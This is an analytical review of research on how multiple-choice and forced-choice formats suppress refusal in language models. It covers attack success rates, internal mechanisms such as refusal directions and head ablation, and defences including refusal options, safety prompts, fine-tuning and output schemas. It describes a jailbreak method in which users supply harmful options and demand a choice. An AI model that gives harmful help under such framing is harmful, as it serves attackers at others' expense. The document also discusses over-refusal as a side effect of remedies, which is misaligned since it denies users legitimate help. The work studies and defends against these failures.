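Even if the jump is real, the reasons may not have caused it, because F5 also restricts the answer to the option. For GPT-4o, that restriction alone accounts for 8.3 of the 9.3 points between F4 and F5. Epifantsev and colleagues provide independent evidence that such instructions affect Llama too. When they added an instruction to reply with a single letter, without changing the question or options, the probability of the model's usual first word of refusal fell from about 50% to about 5%. Their questions were factual, and their instruction allowed no explanation, so this result makes the restriction only a plausible cause of the jump. A simple check would be to run the no-reasons test on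 Llama, as was done with GPT-4o.

Llama's results also count against a simple version of the competing-objectives explanation. F4's instruction to choose is stronger than F3's label, yet the rate fell in both languages.

### Why refusal returns when users ask for a procedure

Unsafe answers were less common on average at F6, which adds a request for a procedure, than at F5. The drop was largest for Llama in Chinese. If unsafe answers simply increased with the number of instructions, they should have been at least as common at F6 as at F5.

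Competing objectives can explain the fall, because asking for a procedure makes the request seem more harmful as well as adding instructions to follow. But the same explanation could also account for a rise, so it predicts very little unless someone can measure the two pressures separately. In their framework, Chen and colleagues say only that rates "may" recover at this point.

The other explanations account for this better. A request for a procedure resembles the open-ended requests that safety training covers, so mismatched generalisation predicts that refusal will return. The model would also have to write material that the options don't contain. And the question is now how to carry out the best option as well as which option is best.

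None of these accounts explains every model. GPT-5-mini's rate moved in the opposite direction, rising from 6.3% at F5 to 19.0% at F6 in Chinese and from 6.7% to 12.0% in English. Qwen3-4B's rate hardly changed in either language.

Llama's behaviour in English is also hard to explain by the structure of the task. The English translation of F6 contains the same additional request, but Llama's rate fell by only 20 points, compared with 72 in Chinese. The difference probably comes from the wording or from how well Llama's safety training works in each language. A phrase in the Chinese prompt may resemble requests that Llama learned to refuse.

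Scoring could also explain part of the fall. Two of the three ASR judge prompts count any preference among the options as unsafe and any explicit refusal as safe, but they don't specify which rule takes priority when a model names an option and then declines to describe the procedure. Such answers should be more common at F6, where there is more to decline. If the judges usually scored them as safe, refusal would appear to recover more than it did.

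### An experiment to separate the causes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formats vary in both the pressure to choose and the amount of explanation requested, so they don't isolate a single cause. Each format adds an element to the one before, so the results show the effect of adding that element to the earlier ones, but not its effect alone or in other combinations. A factorial experiment would test the combinations.

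The smallest useful version would separate the two things that F5 adds to F4. It would need four prompts, all with the same options and the same instruction to choose.

| | No request for reasons | Request for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Free to answer in any form | GPT-4o 21.7%, Llama 16.0% | Not reported |
| Restricted to the option | GPT-4o 30.0%, Llama not reported | GPT-4o 31.0%, Llama 78.0% |

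Only one cell is missing for GPT-4o, the rate of unsafe answers under the wording used in the published shuffling test. For that test, Chen and colleagues report only how consistent the model's choices were.

A fuller version would vary four things:

- whether the options are harmful or harmless, or there are none
- whether the prompt leaves the model free, tells it to choose, or restricts it to the option
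- whether the prompt asks for reasons
- whether it asks for a procedure

Questions with options have 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Questions without options add only four more, because an instruction to choose makes no sense there. Testing 300 questions in all 28 combinations would take 8,400 responses per model and language, four times as many as the seven existing formats need.

Each instruction would also need several wordings, because Llama's results in Chinese and English suggest that a single phrase can have a large effect. Shuffling the options in every condition would keep their order from distorting the comparison.

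The scoring would also have to change, because attack success rate (ASR) combines choosing an option with giving harmful help. Judges could record refusals, selections and new harmful content separately. The harmless-options condition would then be a fair test of whether models choose out of habit, because a selection would count the same whether the options were harmful or harmless.

Raman and colleagues had some models work on a question before seeing its options. A safety test could add another condition based on this design, in which the model decides whether a request is acceptable before seeing the options. If forced choices weaken refusal by replacing that decision with a comparison, making the decision first should protect refusal. If they weaken it by supplying content, the model should still comply once the options appear.

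## What happens inside the model

Changing a prompt and counting the answers can show which parts of the prompt matter, but not how a model gets from the prompt to a letter or a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues could study this process in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B because anyone can download these models and inspect them as they run. They argue that a multiple-choice prompt sets off a fast route to an answer letter, which suppresses a slower route to refusal. They have good evidence that the model reaches a letter while refusal stays low, but much weaker evidence that the fast route causes refusal to stay low.

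### Layers, activations and attention heads

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list at any one point is the token's activation. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. If hᵢ is the activation after layer i, then

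hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + attentionᵢ + MLPᵢ

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attention term is itself a sum with one part for each head. Researchers can therefore remove one head's contribution and leave everything else in place. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

After the last layer, the model compares the activation at the end of the prompt with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If one token becomes less probable, others must become more probable, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

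Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and from earlier tokens to later ones. While the model reads a prompt, nothing in layer 25 can affect layer 11. This limits which events inside the model can explain which others.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

Epifantsev and colleagues used questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Experts wrote 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has one correct answer, so the model is not forced to choose between four unsafe options.

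To make open-ended versions, the researchers removed the options and reworded the 830 questions that referred to them. For example, "Which of these directors made the film?" would become "Which director made the film?" They then collected ten responses per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for typical refusal phrases.

Llama almost never refused in multiple choice, and it was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" could also count a model's admission that it doesn't know as a refusal, but if most of the refusals were of that kind, accuracy on those questions should have been lower.

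Epifantsev and colleagues call the open-ended refusal rate substantial, but their appendix shows that refusals were a small minority of the responses.

| Model | Open-ended responses | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36,680 | 3,713 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29,344 | 375 | 1.3% |

So the multiple-choice format can have lowered Llama's refusal rate by at most about ten points and Qwen's by about one. The models apparently responded to most of the test as they would to an ordinary exam. The format may still have a large effect on the remaining questions, but there aren't many of them. Llama can have refused at most 618 questions six or more times out of ten, since 3,713 / 6 ≈ 618.8. For Qwen, one of the main tests had only 67 questions that it had ever refused.

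### Reading an answer before it is finished

The model produces probabilities only after its last layer, but researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to apply the same final step to an earlier activation and see which token is most probable at that point. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found the technique unreliable, partly because different layers can represent the same information in different ways. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens too much probability at nearly every layer.

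Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

pᵢ(y | x) = softmax(W · norm(Aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ))_y

Here pᵢ(y | x) is the probability of token y after layer i, given the prompt x. W holds the stored token vectors, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The matrix Aᵢ and the constant bᵢ convert the activation into the form the last layer would use. Researchers train both so that pᵢ matches the model's final output as closely as possible, and they leave the model unchanged.

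Epifantsev and colleagues used this lens to track the letter of the correct answer in multiple choice and the usual first word of a refusal in both formats. For Llama, that word is "I". For Qwen, they counted both "I" and "As", because some of its refusals begin "As a language model".

On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The rise looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version, and the probability of the refusal word stayed near zero throughout. On open-ended questions, the probability of the refusal word rose gradually, starting at about layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen. It rose much further on the questions that Llama usually refused. The pattern held in all three subjects.

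The flat refusal line in multiple choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format. Nearly every multiple-choice prompt in the training set ends in a letter. A lens could therefore predict 25% for each letter and almost nothing for "I", regardless of the activation, and still match the final output fairly well. Such a lens would show no sign of refusal at any layer, whatever the model was doing.

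The jump in the correct letter doesn't have this problem, because the constant bᵢ is the same for every question and so can't indicate which letter is right. That information has to come from the activation. The gap between refused and answered open-ended questions is convincing for the same reason. A single lens trained on both formats would give a fairer test of whether a refusal starts to form in multiple choice and then fades.

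Other work supports this account of when a model selects its answer letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the same harmless question twice with the options in a different order, so that the right answer was A in one run and B in the other. They then copied the activation at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, copying the activation at layer 24 alone changed the answer from A to B, and they traced this effect to a single attention head. Later layers mostly made the chosen letter more probable. The layers that mattered differed between models, but Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar sequence.

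They also found that when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in later layers. These models apparently favour the usual letters as soon as they detect a multiple-choice question. That habit could help make a letter more likely than a refusal, although these experiments involved no refusals.

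### A direction for refusal

The tuned lens tracks particular words. A model could also represent refusal in its activations without yet favouring any word, so Epifantsev and colleagues looked for it another way.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on harmful prompts and subtracted the average on harmless prompts, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

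Epifantsev and colleagues sorted their prompts, which came from a public safety dataset called BeaverTails, by whether the model refused them:

rᵢ = (mean of hᵢ over refused prompts) − (mean of hᵢ over answered prompts)

They then measured how closely the activation for each test question pointed along that direction, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(hᵢ, rᵢ) = (hᵢ · rᵢ) / (|hᵢ| × |rᵢ|)

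A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. With 4,096 numbers in each list, two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a small cosine can reflect more than chance. These are the results for Llama at layer 11, where the direction showed up most strongly.

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
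| Usually refused questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |

In the open-ended format, the cosine was higher for questions that Llama refused more often. In the multiple-choice format that pattern disappeared, and the cosine for every question was close to that of the harmless prompts. In Qwen the difference was in the same direction but very small, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

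The paper's abstract describes the multiple-choice activations as about three times further from the refusal direction. The cosine is about three times smaller, but the angle changes only from about 83 to 88 degrees. Distance from the harmless prompts is easier to interpret. The open-ended questions lie roughly a quarter of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one, while the multiple-choice versions lie about 2% of the way. Multiple choice therefore removes nearly all of a signal that was already fairly weak in the open-ended questions.

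A multiple-choice prompt also differs from an open-ended one in ways unrelated to harm, such as its length, list of options and final cue to answer. Any of these could shift the cosine. For instance, if harmless multiple-choice questions had a cosine of −0.03, a cosine of 0.036 on hazardous ones would mean that a good part of the refusal signal remained. Testing harmless questions in both formats would show how much of the drop comes from format alone.

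Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because a model lacks some ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, producing more refusals but also more over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal. A low cosine with one direction therefore doesn't rule out a refusal signal along another.

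Refusal may work differently in multiple choice than in written answers. Arditi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues derived a direction from multiple-choice examples. Steering with it changed how often a model refused in multiple choice, but not in long written answers. A direction derived from ordinary prompts, like the one in the Llama test, might change refusal in written answers but not in multiple choice.

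### Recognising harm and refusing

A model that answers a hazardous multiple-choice question may have failed to detect the hazard, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that detecting harm and refusing can occur separately. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and compared activations at the end of the user's text with activations at the end of the whole prompt, which includes a few markers that the software adds after the user's text to show that it is the model's turn.

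Researchers examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the user's text, the activations for these requests resembled those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. A model about to refuse "how do I kill the lights in my room?" could therefore have represented the question as harmless at the end of the user's text.

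The team then derived one direction in the model's activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell the two apart, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a harmless request the right reply is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Shifting the activations towards harmfulness changed the reply to "Certainly", because the model now treated the request as harmful, while shifting them towards refusal generally left it at "No".

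They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A forced choice could work either way. The difference matters for Chen and colleagues' account, which holds that a forced choice shifts the question from whether to respond to which option is best. If the harmfulness signal survived, the information needed for refusal would be present but unused. If it faded, the multiple-choice layout would have changed how the model represents the request.

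Epifantsev and colleagues present their result as an extension of Zhao's, in that the format can determine whether the same hazardous content triggers refusal. But they didn't measure harmfulness separately, and their refusal measure may partly reflect it. For Llama, they took the activation five tokens before the end of the prompt, at the marker that closes the user's message. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the position directly before that marker and refusal well after it. The refused prompts in BeaverTails were presumably more harmful on average than the answered ones, so the direction could track either harmfulness or refusal.

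Repeating Zhao's measurements on multiple-choice questions would help, provided researchers take the activations after the options. A model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the end of the question can't reflect options that come later.

### Removing the letter heads

The evidence so far is correlational. To test for a cause, Epifantsev and colleagues looked for the attention heads that push Llama towards an answer letter and switched them off, a procedure called ablation. If those heads suppress refusal, Llama should refuse again once they are off.

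They scored head j in layer i by how much it adds to the scores of the four letters:

g(i, j) = average over questions of Σ W[y] · norm(oᵢⱼ), summed over y = A, B, C, D

Here oᵢⱼ is the head's output and W[y] is the stored vector for letter y. Because the formula sums over all four letters, a head that favours the right letter scores no higher than one that favours all four equally. This is suitable because the alternative to refusing is answering with any letter, right or wrong.

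The researchers chose the heads using one set of questions and tested them on other questions that Llama usually refused when open-ended but answered correctly in multiple choice. They switched off up to ten heads, about 1% of the total, by either setting each head's output to zero or replacing that output with its average on open-ended questions that Llama never refused. As a control, switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed very little.

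| | Before | After removing ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct letter | about 0.77 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Probability of "I" | 0.007–0.008 | about 0.05 |

Ablation raised the probability of "I" six- or sevenfold, but the correct letter was still about 13 times as probable, so on these averages the model would answer with a letter. After ablation, the probability of "I" was about a tenth of the roughly 0.5 that Llama gives it on questions of this kind when the prompt shows the options without telling it to reply with a letter. The paper's statement that refusal "re-emerges" overstates this change.

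The rise may not even involve refusal in particular. Suppose the four letters together had 97% of the probability at the start, and removing the heads lowered all four scores equally. Each letter would then lose the same proportion as the correct one, and their total would fall to

0.97 × 0.65 / 0.77 ≈ 0.82

Everything else would rise from 3% to 18%, a factor of six. Even if the heads had no special link to refusal, "I" would rise from about 0.0075 to 0.045, close to what the researchers found. The 97% is an assumption, though, and a starting total of 90% would raise "I" to only 0.018. A better test would compare "I" with ordinary opening words such as "The" and "To". If the heads specifically suppress refusal, "I" should gain more than the other words when the heads are removed.

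The order of the layers is a further difficulty.

| Event | Layers in Llama |
|---|---|
| The refusal direction is strongest | 11 |
| The refusal word gains probability (open-ended) | 11–25 |
| The correct letter gains probability (multiple choice) | 15–18 |
| The ablated heads operate | about 24–31 |

In multiple choice, the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11. The ablated heads come at least a dozen layers later, so they can't be what weakens it. The letter's rise between layers 15 and 18 can't be the cause either, unless the model starts choosing earlier than the lens can detect. Something in the prompt must weaken refusal before the letter appears. The late heads might then widen the gap by making the letter more probable, which is a smaller role than the one described in the paper.

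*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides multiple-choice answering into two stages, in which the model decides on an answer and then connects it to a symbol. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) likewise distinguishes attention heads that read the content of the options from heads that copy the chosen label into the output. Heads that add to the letter scores in the last few layers are therefore probably mostly copying. Switching off the heads that read the options would better test whether comparing options displaces refusal.

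In Qwen, ablation hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, and the probability of refusal words stayed near zero. This might mean that the mechanism differs, that Qwen uses more heads for the same function, or that there was little refusal to release, since Qwen seldom refused these questions. The paper's limitations section adds that refusal doesn't return "under the letter-forcing system prompt" either. If that includes Llama, the causal result depends on the prompt's wording as well as on the model.

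### The instruction and the options

The most useful result for prompt writers did not require access to the model's layers. The study's standard multiple-choice and open-ended prompts differed in the options, the role given to the model, and the instruction to reply with only a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore built up the multiple-choice prompt in stages and tested it on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form.

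| What the prompt contains | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|
| Question, options and a cue to answer | about 0.5 |
| The same, with a sentence presenting it as multiple choice | 0.34–0.52 |
| The same, with an instruction to reply with only a letter | about 0.05 |

The last step also raised the correct letter's probability to about 0.75. The results were the same whether the instruction came from the user or the developer's system prompt, and were similar across three different wordings. One of the three sentences in the middle row told the model to choose the correct option, but the model still mostly refused. It stopped refusing when the prompt also ruled out writing anything except a letter.

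The researchers attribute the multiple-choice effect to the format instruction. This is mostly right for Llama on these questions, although the options may have had a small effect of their own. Llama refused each question in at least six of ten open-ended runs, and nearly all its refusals began with "I". Its probability of starting an open-ended answer with "I" was therefore probably around 0.6 or higher, compared with 0.5 once the options appeared.

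This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o gave far fewer unsafe answers when they removed the options. Epifantsev and colleagues kept the options and added the instruction, while Chen and colleagues kept a request to answer and removed the options. In both studies, showing the options without an instruction had little effect on the model tested, but combining them with an instruction had a large effect. Neither result shows that the instruction would work as well without options.

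An instruction to reply with only a letter should make every other opening word less likely, including "The" at the start of an ordinary answer. The drop in the probability of "I", which often opens a refusal, is therefore partly a result of following the instruction. The safety concern is that refusals were not exempt from this effect. A model that prioritized refusal would have kept "I" probable on these questions while "The" and "To" became less likely.

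The results for Qwen are harder to interpret. It settled on a letter only when given the instruction, but a response that doesn't begin with a letter isn't necessarily a refusal, since it could begin "The correct answer is B".

### How far the first word can be trusted

Most of these measurements treat "I" as the first word of a response as a sign of refusal, which works better for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's other open-ended answers seldom began with "I", but they far outnumbered its refusals. By the published rates, about 3,690 refusals and 560 other answers began with "I", so about 87% of the responses that began with it were refusals. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 354 refusals and 232 other answers, or about 60%.

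The researchers checked only on open-ended responses that these words signal a refusal. In multiple choice, "I" could also begin "I would choose B". This ambiguity matters most for the ablation test, where "I" has a probability of 0.05 and the rest of the sentence is unknown. Letting the altered model write complete responses and counting the refusals would resolve it.

A longer answer is also hard to predict from its first word. Chen and colleagues' F5 prompts ask for reasons after the choice, so a model could name an option and then decline to defend it. Epifantsev and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so their account of how a letter replaces a refusal applies most directly to models that must answer at once. A model that reasons first writes many tokens before its answer, and any of those tokens could lead it to refuse.

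It is also unclear how much of this applies to larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so refusal directions aren't limited to small models. But the layer timings come from two models with 8 billion parameters, and the ablation result comes from only one of them.

No one has shown that the mechanism is the same when every option is unsafe. On the hazardous-knowledge questions, the clearest internal change is that the correct letter becomes more probable, but an all-unsafe question has no correct letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a model's preference for the right letter is weaker and more variable on tasks it does badly, so the probability might spread more evenly over the four letters when none of them is right. Their combined probability could still be high enough to make refusal unlikely. But if the model had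 to recognise a correct answer before it settled on a letter, refusal would be more likely on an all-unsafe question. Measuring the four letters' combined probability on both kinds of question, with the same instruction, would show which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

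## Restoring the ability to refuse

Developers can test remedies for forced-choice questions without knowing exactly how these questions weaken refusal. Chen and colleagues tried adding a refusal option to the prompt, adding a safety instruction, and fine-tuning a model on refusals. Each remedy greatly reduced unsafe answers in at least one model, but the tests were narrow, and the researchers reported results on harmless questions only for fine-tuning.

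### Adding an option to decline

Chen and colleagues added a fifth option, "E. I refuse to answer", after the four harmful options in their English F5 prompts. They left the rest of each prompt unchanged, so a model could now refuse and still follow the instruction to choose.

| Model | Attack success rate without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
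| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

The rate fell by more than 80% in every model except Llama. Llama chose the refusal option in 2.0% of cases, refused in its own words in 33.3%, and gave an unsafe answer in the rest. Without the option, 30% of its answers were already safe, so only 16 more of the 300 answers were safe with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

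It isn't clear why Llama ignored the option. The prompt still included the instruction to select the "most likely" option, and "I refuse to answer" is an odd reply to that instruction. Small models may also pick the usual letters A to D more readily than E. Chen and colleagues tested only one wording, always in last place, so a different wording or position might work better.

Llama's result would probably be worse in software that enforces the format, because Llama could not refuse in its own words and would have to pick one of the five letters on those 100 questions. Its rate of unsafe choices would stay at 64.7% if it picked E every time, and would rise to 98.0% if it never picked E.

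### Who controls the prompt

A refusal option protects a developer who writes the form. Suppose visitors to the cinema's website pick a question from a menu, and the assistant must reply with one of four prepared answers. If the developer adds "I can't say" to the list, the assistant can keep the ending secret.

Including a refusal option doesn't help if the visitor writes the question, because someone who types in four possible endings and demands a choice will leave out "I can't say". Chen and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. The developer's software could add a refusal option to such messages automatically, but it would first have to recognise them, and the visitor could tell the assistant to ignore the added option.

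A safety instruction in the system prompt can be used in both cases, because the developer writes the system prompt no matter who writes the question. (People who run an open model on their own computer also control the system prompt.) Chen and colleagues used a short instruction that told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest and to "strictly prioritize safety and ethics". It didn't mention multiple choice. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same drop as with the refusal option.

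They tested this only on GPT-4o, which had also responded well to the refusal option. Llama would have been a harder and more informative test. The format instruction was in the user's message, whereas many developers put theirs in the system prompt. Epifantsev and colleagues found that telling Llama to reply with only a letter made its usual first word of refusal equally unlikely whether the instruction was in the user's message or the system prompt. A developer who asks for strict safety and a single letter in the same system prompt may therefore be giving the model conflicting instructions, and this test doesn't show which one the model would follow.

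Chen and colleagues don't report how either change to the prompt affected harmless questions. An instruction to prioritise safety strictly could plausibly cause over-refusal.

### Whether models use a way out

Research on other extra options suggests how a refusal option might affect answers to harmless questions. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to questions that all had a definite answer. On true-or-false logic questions, three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. On questions with four options, accuracy fell by only about one point.

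If a refusal option has an effect similar to that of "Unknown", it should do little harm on a form with four options but could do much more on a form with two, such as "approve" and "reject". The comparison is loose, though, because "Unknown" expresses doubt rather than refusal.

Ling and colleagues argue that the abstentions were largely a reaction to the prompt. When they removed "Unknown" and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it, the models got about 66% right. Random guessing would give 50%, so if the models knew a share w of these answers and guessed the rest,

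w + (1 − w)/2 = 0.66

and w is 32%. On this simple calculation the models knew about a third of the answers and may have been right to be unsure of the others.

The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A model might likewise choose a refusal option, E, because it is the odd one out. Adding an irrelevant fifth option to the harmful questions would test this. If unsafe answers also fell sharply with that option, the wording of the refusal would matter less than the presence of an option that doesn't answer the question.

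Models can also fail to choose an opt-out option when it is the right answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on hard selection problems with a "none of the above" option. None of them chose it when a valid answer existed. When no valid answer existed, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open 120-billion-parameter model chose it in 56% to 61% of cases, but a Claude 4.5 model chose it in only 3%. The models may have failed in some cases because they didn't notice that the problem had no solution, and a harmful request is probably easier to notice. Still, the Claude result is a reason not to assume that every capable model will use the option.

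*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models for social bias with and without a neutral choice such as "Prefer not to answer". Adding that choice rarely shifted the results by more than five points, and when models gave a definite answer, their preferences closely matched those in the forced-choice version. According to the paper, judging models only by how often they abstain gives "a deceptive sense of safety". Likewise, Qwen3-Max's rate of 1.0% with a refusal option depends on the question format as well as the model, since the same model's rate is 66.0% without the option.

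### Training on refusals

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it could help even when the user writes the question. Chen and colleagues ran a small pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the refusal option had barely helped. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The first attempt used only harmful questions in the F5 format, each paired with a refusal. The model then refused harmless multiple-choice questions as well. Every F5 prompt in its training had ended in a refusal, so the model could predict the refusal from the format without considering the content. A cinema assistant trained only to refuse multiple-choice questions about spoilers might also refuse to say which of four screens is showing the matinee.

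In the second attempt, they trained the model on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with ordinary answers, all in the F5 format. Only half the examples in that format were now refusals, so the model had to use the content to tell the two groups apart. They tested it on 60 new questions of each kind.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, harmful questions | 65.0% | 0.0% |
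| Accuracy, harmless questions | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Refusals, harmless questions | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Unsafe answers fell from 39 to none, a change far too large to be due to chance. The gain in accuracy is only four questions and may well be due to chance.

As with the zeros out of 90 on open-ended questions, the true rate behind zero out of 60 could be above zero, here up to about 5%, since (1 − 0.049)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. The same limit applies to the zero refusals on harmless questions, where it may matter more in practice. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 harmless questions a day would wrongly refuse about 500 of them.

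The harmful test questions were all in Chinese and in the F5 format, which was also the training format. The pilot doesn't show whether the model would refuse when the wording changes, when the prompt requires a bare letter or a procedure, or when the question is in English. The 60 questions may also have been easier than the full Chinese set. Before training, Llama gave unsafe answers to 65.0% of them, compared with 78.0% of the full set at F5, and a random sample of 60 would seldom have a rate that low.

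The pilot's harmless questions had right answers, like those in an ordinary quiz, so they were probably easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Over-refusal is more likely on a multiple-choice question about how to blow up a balloon, or on content-moderation tasks. A model could pass the pilot's test on harmless questions and still refuse too often on both.

### Training on safe options

Wang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions as training data, but each of theirs had a safe option. They took more than 900 safety questions from Do-Not-Answer, a public dataset, and wrote a safe and an unsafe option for each, as they had for their test. They then trained models to choose the safe option. They call this contrast distillation because the model is trained on good answers paired with bad ones instead of only copying good answers.

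They trained five models with 6 to 20 billion parameters for two passes through the data. Afterwards, nearly all scored above 80% on the Consistent Safety Score, the share of questions a model passes in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. ChatGLM2-6B's score rose by 69.3 points. It had passed only 17.3% of the multiple-choice questions before this training, so its final score was between 69.3% and 86.7%. Training the same model on open-ended answers had raised its multiple-choice pass rate by only 12 points.

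The test questions didn't overlap with the training questions, and the models still tended to choose safe options when the researchers switched to a much plainer prompt. So the models learned more than a set of answers or a single template, but they may have learned a shortcut. In all five examples that Wang and colleagues publish from their test set, the safe option begins "I'm sorry", and none of the unsafe ones do. The researchers built the training options the same way, so a model could do well on both sets by choosing whichever reply starts with an apology. Testing the models with safe options that give useful advice without apologising would show whether they had learned anything broader.

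This training doesn't teach a model what to do when every option is unsafe, and it might strengthen the tendency to always choose one. But a model that has learned to pick out refusals might also be more likely to choose "I refuse to answer", which Llama failed to do. It would be easy to test the two remedies together.

Wang and colleagues report only safety results for the fine-tuned models, so it is also unknown whether these models over-refuse. Chen and colleagues' first attempt shows how easily over-refusal can go unnoticed, since a model that refused every multiple-choice question would have had a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

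### Forms and schemas

Chen and colleagues suggest that structured systems should include states such as "unsafe", "refuse" or "escalate to human review". They didn't test this proposal, though their refusal option is a simple version of it. In software, such states would go in the output schema, which lists the fields that a model must fill in and the values it may use. The cinema's schema might have three fields:

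- status, which can be "answered", "declined" or "needs a person"
- choice, which can be A, B, C, D or empty
- message, which is a short note to the visitor

The schema's details could decide whether it works. The status field should probably come first, because a model generates text in order and would otherwise output a letter before indicating whether it declines. The choice field must be allowed to stay empty, or a model that declines will still have to name an ending. The "needs a person" status is useful only if somebody reads the cases marked with it.

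The surrounding software matters as well. Programs often try again when a model's output doesn't fit the schema, and a refusal in the model's own words looks like any other formatting error. Suppose the assistant declines nine times in ten, and the software makes up to five attempts, with some randomness in each. The chance that it eventually names an ending is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

instead of 10%. A separate "declined" status lets the software stop after the first refusal.

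A valid output can still be wrong. Ray (2026) showed this in *The Constraint Tax* with a harmless calendar task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned meeting requests into structured entries. When the prompt only described the format, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the same format, every entry was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, an error that a calendar program would have accepted.

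Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely and applying the format afterwards. In a small comparison of four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, against 26.8% when the software enforced an answer-only format from the start. The effect of enforcement varied, and one of the small models in the main experiment did better with it.

Ray didn't study refusal, but letting a model write freely before formatting its answer could also help there, because the model would have room to decline. The formatting step would need a "declined" value, or it might turn the refusal back into an answer letter. Writing freely still wouldn't guarantee a refusal, since reasoning did little to protect Qwen3-8B.

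### Checking the content separately

A developer can also have a separate model or classifier check each exchange for harm. This would work no matter who wrote the question, and it wouldn't depend on the main model breaking the required format to refuse. The checker would need to see the question and options as well as the answer, because an answer like "B" looks harmless by itself.

Chen and colleagues didn't test such a safeguard, but their scoring method provides indirect evidence that it could work. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to about a third of the English F5 questions, and it was also the judge that labelled most of those answers unsafe. It could evidently recognise many of its own harmful answers when asked to judge them.

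In the human check, the judge missed few unsafe responses, but it also wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the safe ones (about seven of roughly 148, calculated from the published accuracy figures). That would be far too many for a busy service. The rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, because these were safe responses to harmful questions, but nobody has measured that rate with these prompts.

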